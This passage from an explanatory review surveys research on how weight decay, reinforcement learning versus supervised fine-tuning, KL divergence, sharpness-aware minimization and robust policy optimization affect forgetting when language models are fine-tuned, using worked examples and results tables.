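new weight = weight after the gradient step − learning rate × λ × old weight

The number λ sets the strength of weight decay, and 0.1 is the usual default. With a learning rate of 0.0004, a weight that received no gradient would halve in about 17,000 steps if λ were 0.1, and in about 1,700 if λ were 1.

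Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters at different values of λ, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. Six required step-by-step reasoning, five tested language understanding and common sense, and one concerned safety. The table gives the best values of λ for pretraining and for average performance on the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

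| Model | Pretraining tokens per parameter | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Values above the default gave better fine-tuned models in every group. The researchers tried only three values for the 4-billion-parameter model and four for the OLMo-2 model with longer pretraining, so the best settings for those two models are approximate.

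A better score after fine-tuning does not by itself prove greater plasticity, because the model may have started out better. In most of the groups, stronger weight decay also improved pretraining up to a point. The OLMo-2 models trained on 140 tokens per parameter give clearer evidence. Their pretraining loss rose from 2.6088 at a λ of 0.1 to 2.6208 at 0.3 and 2.7064 at 1.0, yet the two models with higher losses did better after fine-tuning.

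The strongest decay also lowered accuracy in this group before fine-tuning. Average accuracy on five general benchmarks was 61% at a λ of 0.1, 60% at 0.3 and 56% at 1.0. Han and colleagues also found that models which learned the new tasks better sometimes lost more of their old abilities during fine-tuning.

With stronger decay, probes could read a text's sentiment and topic more accurately from the models' hidden activity, and the gap between error on training text and error on fresh text shrank. The weight matrices that control attention also fell in rank, meaning they relied on fewer independent directions. Dohare and colleagues' image networks lost plasticity as the rank of their hidden activity fell, but that is a different measure from the rank of the weights. Han and colleagues accept that none of these changes has been shown to cause the improvement. They also expect that the best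 λ may keep falling with longer pretraining, as it did between 20 and 140 tokens per parameter.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

Fine-tuning can spoil features that already suited the new task, a problem known as feature distortion. Kumar and colleagues described it in 2022 and argued that fine-tuning can damage pretrained knowledge needed for inputs unlike the fine-tuning data. Springer and colleagues draw on this argument.

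In a small example network, one hidden unit adds two input numbers. The correct output is their sum, so the pretrained feature is perfect. The new readout weight starts at 0.5 and should be 1. The fine-tuning data contain only the input (1, 0).

If training changes only the readout, its weight rises to 1 and the network gives the right output for every input. If training changes both layers in very small steps, the hidden unit's first weight rises to 1.20 and the readout weight rises only to 0.83, because their product is then 1 and the fine-tuning error is zero. The hidden unit's second weight receives no gradient and stays at 1, so the output for (0, 1) is 0.83 instead of 1.

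Training the readout first would prevent the damage in this network. Language models usually keep their pretrained readout during fine-tuning, but training on answers very different from those the model would have given can similarly push its features to change.

### Supplied answers and the model's own answers

In supervised fine-tuning, people or another model supply the answers, and training makes those answers more likely:

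loss = −log(probability of the supplied answer)

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program scores them. The loss for each answer is

loss = −advantage × log(probability of the model's own answer)

An answer's advantage is its score minus the average score of the answers to the same question, though some methods also rescale it. If one of four answers is right and earns 1 point, the average is 0.25, so the right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25. Training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Researchers call these answers on-policy data because they come from the current version of the model.

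In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much the two methods make a model forget. They trained the language model Qwen 2.5 3B on math problems, chemistry questions and using software tools, and trained the robot-control model OpenVLA 7B to pick up a can. To measure forgetting, they tested the language model on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming, and tested the robot model on an old task, opening and closing drawers.

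The researchers trained dozens of language models with different settings to compare forgetting at equal accuracy on the new task. With reinforcement learning, scores on old tasks hardly changed as the new task improved. Supervised fine-tuning lowered those scores, and in math they dropped sharply even when the gains on the new task were small. In another test on the chemistry questions, Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters started with better general abilities but showed the same trade-off under supervised fine-tuning.

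Unlike supervised training, reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers and makes wrong ones less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two differences separately on the chemistry questions, using two more methods. One trained only on the model's own correct answers and forgot as little as ordinary reinforcement learning. The other used supplied answers but also made wrong ones less likely, and it behaved like supervised training. Forgetting therefore depended on the source of the answers.

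### Predicting forgetting from the new task

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under both methods. The best was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL divergence = sum over answers of p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is the base model's probability for an answer, and q is the fine-tuned model's. The researchers averaged the KL divergence, KL(base‖fine-tuned), over inputs from the new task, so calculating it requires no data from old tasks.

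Suppose the base model answers "yes" and "no" 50% of the time each, and the fine-tuned model answers "yes" 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.1), or 0.51. If the fine-tuned model answers "yes" 99% of the time, the divergence is 1.61. It grows without limit as fine-tuning removes an answer that the base model often gave. If the two models were swapped in the formula, the values would be 0.37 and 0.64, and the divergence could not exceed 0.69.

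The most thorough test used a small image network that had learned to recognize both clothing and digits. During fine-tuning, it only had to label each even digit with any even number and each odd digit with any odd number, so many different sets of probabilities were equally correct. For an even digit, a network that gives each of the five even labels a probability of 20% is always right, and so is one that gives "0" a probability of 96% and the other even labels 1% each. If the base network started with the first set of probabilities, moving to the second would produce a KL divergence of 2.08 with no gain in accuracy.

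The researchers measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. They fitted a curve to each possible predictor and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Change between the base and fine-tuned networks | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task, base network first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence on the new task, fine-tuned network first | 0.93 |
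| Total variation distance between outputs on the new task | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between outputs on the new task | 0.56 |
| Weights, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weights, largest stretch in any direction | 0.58 |
| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Hidden activity, Euclidean distance | 0.55 |
| Hidden activity, sum of absolute changes | 0.52 |

In the language models, KL divergence gave a lower but still substantial R² of 0.71.

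The number of changed weights did not explain the difference either. Earlier work had reported that reinforcement learning changes few weights, but Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to bfloat16, a low-precision number format. The next bfloat16 number above 1 is about 1.008, so a much smaller update to a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. When they used a more precise format, reinforcement learning no longer left weights unchanged, and the models performed the same.

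The researchers also changed the training targets to test whether KL divergence matters in itself. They calculated which always-correct distribution of answers was closest to the base network's, then used supervised training on labels drawn from it. The resulting network forgot less than those trained by reinforcement learning. This is the best evidence that the choice of training answers, rather than anything specific to reinforcement learning, reduces forgetting.

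The theory behind the result is simple when answers are either right or wrong. Suppose a base model gives correct answer A with a probability of 50%, correct answer B with 10% and a wrong answer with 40%. Removing the wrong answer and rescaling the rest gives A 83% and B 17%. Of all the models that give only correct answers, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model, 0.51, when the fine-tuned model comes first in the formula. Training on supervised data that always gives B as the answer moves the model to a divergence of 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning reaches the closest correct model under simplifying conditions, which neural networks generally do not meet.

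### A case where supervised training forgets less

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but they doubt that KL divergence fully explains this. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on three tasks. The supplied answers came from a larger Llama model. For the two largest models, the table gives the gain in accuracy on the trained task and the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

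| Model and trained task | Supervised gain | Supervised drop | Reinforcement gain | Reinforcement drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
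| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Some of these drops may reflect a change in how the model answers rather than lost knowledge. After supervised training on the puzzles, Llama 8B's win rate against GPT-4 on a test of ordinary conversation fell from 41.6% to 0%. A drop this large could mean that the model had started to answer everything in the style of the puzzles. Shenfeld and colleagues warn that such changes can look like a real loss of ability in benchmark scores.

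Chen and colleagues explain the advantage of reinforcement learning with a simple model in which all possible answers lie along a line. A peak of probability represents old knowledge, and a target elsewhere on the line represents the new task. Supervised training spreads probability until it covers all the supplied answers, while reinforcement learning concentrates it on high-scoring answers the model already gives.

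When the model had only one hump, supervised training forgot less than reinforcement learning. By the time each method had gained 0.9 in overlap with the new target, supervised training had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old knowledge and reinforcement learning had lost 0.70. A single hump has to leave its old position to reach the new one, but supervised training stretched it, so more of it stayed behind. When the model had a second hump, reinforcement learning moved that hump to the target and left the old one largely intact, while supervised training drew probability away from the old hump and lost 0.12 of the overlap. Reinforcement learning also began to forget when the target was very far away.

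A language model has many abilities, so the version with two humps is probably the better analogy. But it is still an analogy, and Chen and colleagues say that a proper theory is missing.

Their measurements also weaken the case for KL divergence as a general predictor of forgetting. Across models, tasks and methods, its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52. This may be partly because the divergence was far larger for the arithmetic puzzles than for the other tasks, which makes pooled figures hard to interpret. But it also predicted forgetting poorly within tasks. In six comparisons that Chen and colleagues list between supervised training on a larger model's answers and supervised training on the initial model's own correct answers, the method with the larger divergence caused more forgetting in only two. Reinforcement learning had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting in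 all six cases.

The results for the initial model's own answers fit the theory especially poorly. Keeping only a model's correct answers should produce the closest possible target, but the 1-billion-parameter Llama still lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on such answers to general-knowledge questions. It also diverged far from the initial model, even though the target was close. When the researchers instead had the model write new answers before each pass through the data, supervised training caused little or no forgetting, so the answers apparently need to be updated as the model changes.

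### Base models that withstand later training

The company that trains a base model often has no control over how others fine-tune it, so some researchers try to make the base model more robust. Watts and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for weights where the error stays low if the weights change slightly. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the error fastest, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights.

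When a 60-million-parameter model was fine-tuned on code, its pretraining loss rose by about 0.1 if it had been pretrained with SAM and 0.5 if it had been pretrained the standard way, compared at the same loss on the code. The researchers then trained OLMo-2-1B, which had already seen 4 trillion tokens, on another 50 billion with or without SAM. Before fine-tuning, the SAM version scored slightly lower on benchmarks, averaging 42.9 compared with 43.2. But it forgot 31% less after fine-tuning on math problems and 35% less after fine-tuning on instructions. It had no advantage after fine-tuning on music data.

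Higher peak learning rates and a shorter final decay of the learning rate also reduced later forgetting in small models. As with weight decay, the best settings for the base model were not the best for the fine-tuned one. The base model performed best when the learning-rate decay took up 20% of pretraining, but fine-tuning did the least harm when the decay took up 5%, the shortest period the researchers tried.

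Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, protect the model's behavior against changes in its output. Their method, FRPO, trains a model to keep earning a high reward even if later fine-tuning moves its outputs by a limited KL divergence. In practice it replaces the average reward for each question with

robust reward = −λ × ln(average of exp(−reward ÷ λ))

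A small value of this λ, which is unrelated to weight decay, penalizes inconsistent answers. Suppose one model always earns 0.7, while another earns 1 on three-quarters of its attempts and 0 on the rest, averaging 0.75. With a λ of 10, the second model still scores higher, at 0.74. With a λ of 1, it scores only 0.64, so training favors the consistent model.

Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on math by reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned it on code. With the ordinary average reward, its math accuracy fell from 73.0% to 42.3%. With FRPO at the best λ, it fell from 73.0% to 64.5%, and both versions became equally good at coding. Reinforcement learning may do little damage to older abilities, but the ability it teaches can still weaken in the next round of training.

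In a separate experiment on safety training, the researchers compared FRPO with a version of SAM. After fine-tuning on math problems, models trained with SAM preserved safe behavior better than those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and models trained with FRPO preserved it best. This suggests that preparing for changes in output is more useful than preparing for changes in weights, though the comparison covers only one kind of fine-tuning.

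Another approach is to mix fine-tuning data into pretraining. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that this helped models retain what they had learned from that data after a further round of fine-tuning, in all four training sequences in the study.

### Staying close in output or inside

In Shenfeld and colleagues' digit network, changes in hidden activity predicted forgetting poorly, but they measured those changes as plain distances, which also count harmless rotations. In their language models, changes in geometry tracked forgetting better. They compared models of similar accuracy on the new task using CKNNA, a version of CKA that considers only pairs of inputs that are close neighbors in both models. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, similarity to the base model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning, which caused less forgetting, and 0.56 after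 supervised training.

Rofin and colleagues found a similar link within supervised training. They fine-tuned four models of about one billion parameters each at several learning rates and compared them at equal loss on the fine-tuning data. Higher learning rates caused more forgetting and turned the main directions of the hidden activity further away from those of the base model. But neither study tested geometry and KL divergence as competing predictors across the same large set of models.

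On present evidence, the amount a model's outputs change during fine-tuning is a better predictor of retention than the amount its weights or the activity of single units change. Whether it is also a better predictor than change in the geometry of the model's representations is unknown. The direct evidence for outputs comes mainly from the digit network, where choosing answers closer to the network's original outputs reduced forgetting. Chen and colleagues' results show that output change is unreliable for comparing one kind of supervised training with another.

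Staying close to the original model's outputs on the new task cannot guarantee that a fine-tuned model retains old tasks. In the two-weight model, the harmful and harmless updates gave the same output for the new input, so no measure of output on the new task could distinguish them, although only the harmless update preserved the old answer. KL divergence on the new task can predict forgetting only if changes in output there accompany changes on old tasks, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not yet know why the two are linked in language models.
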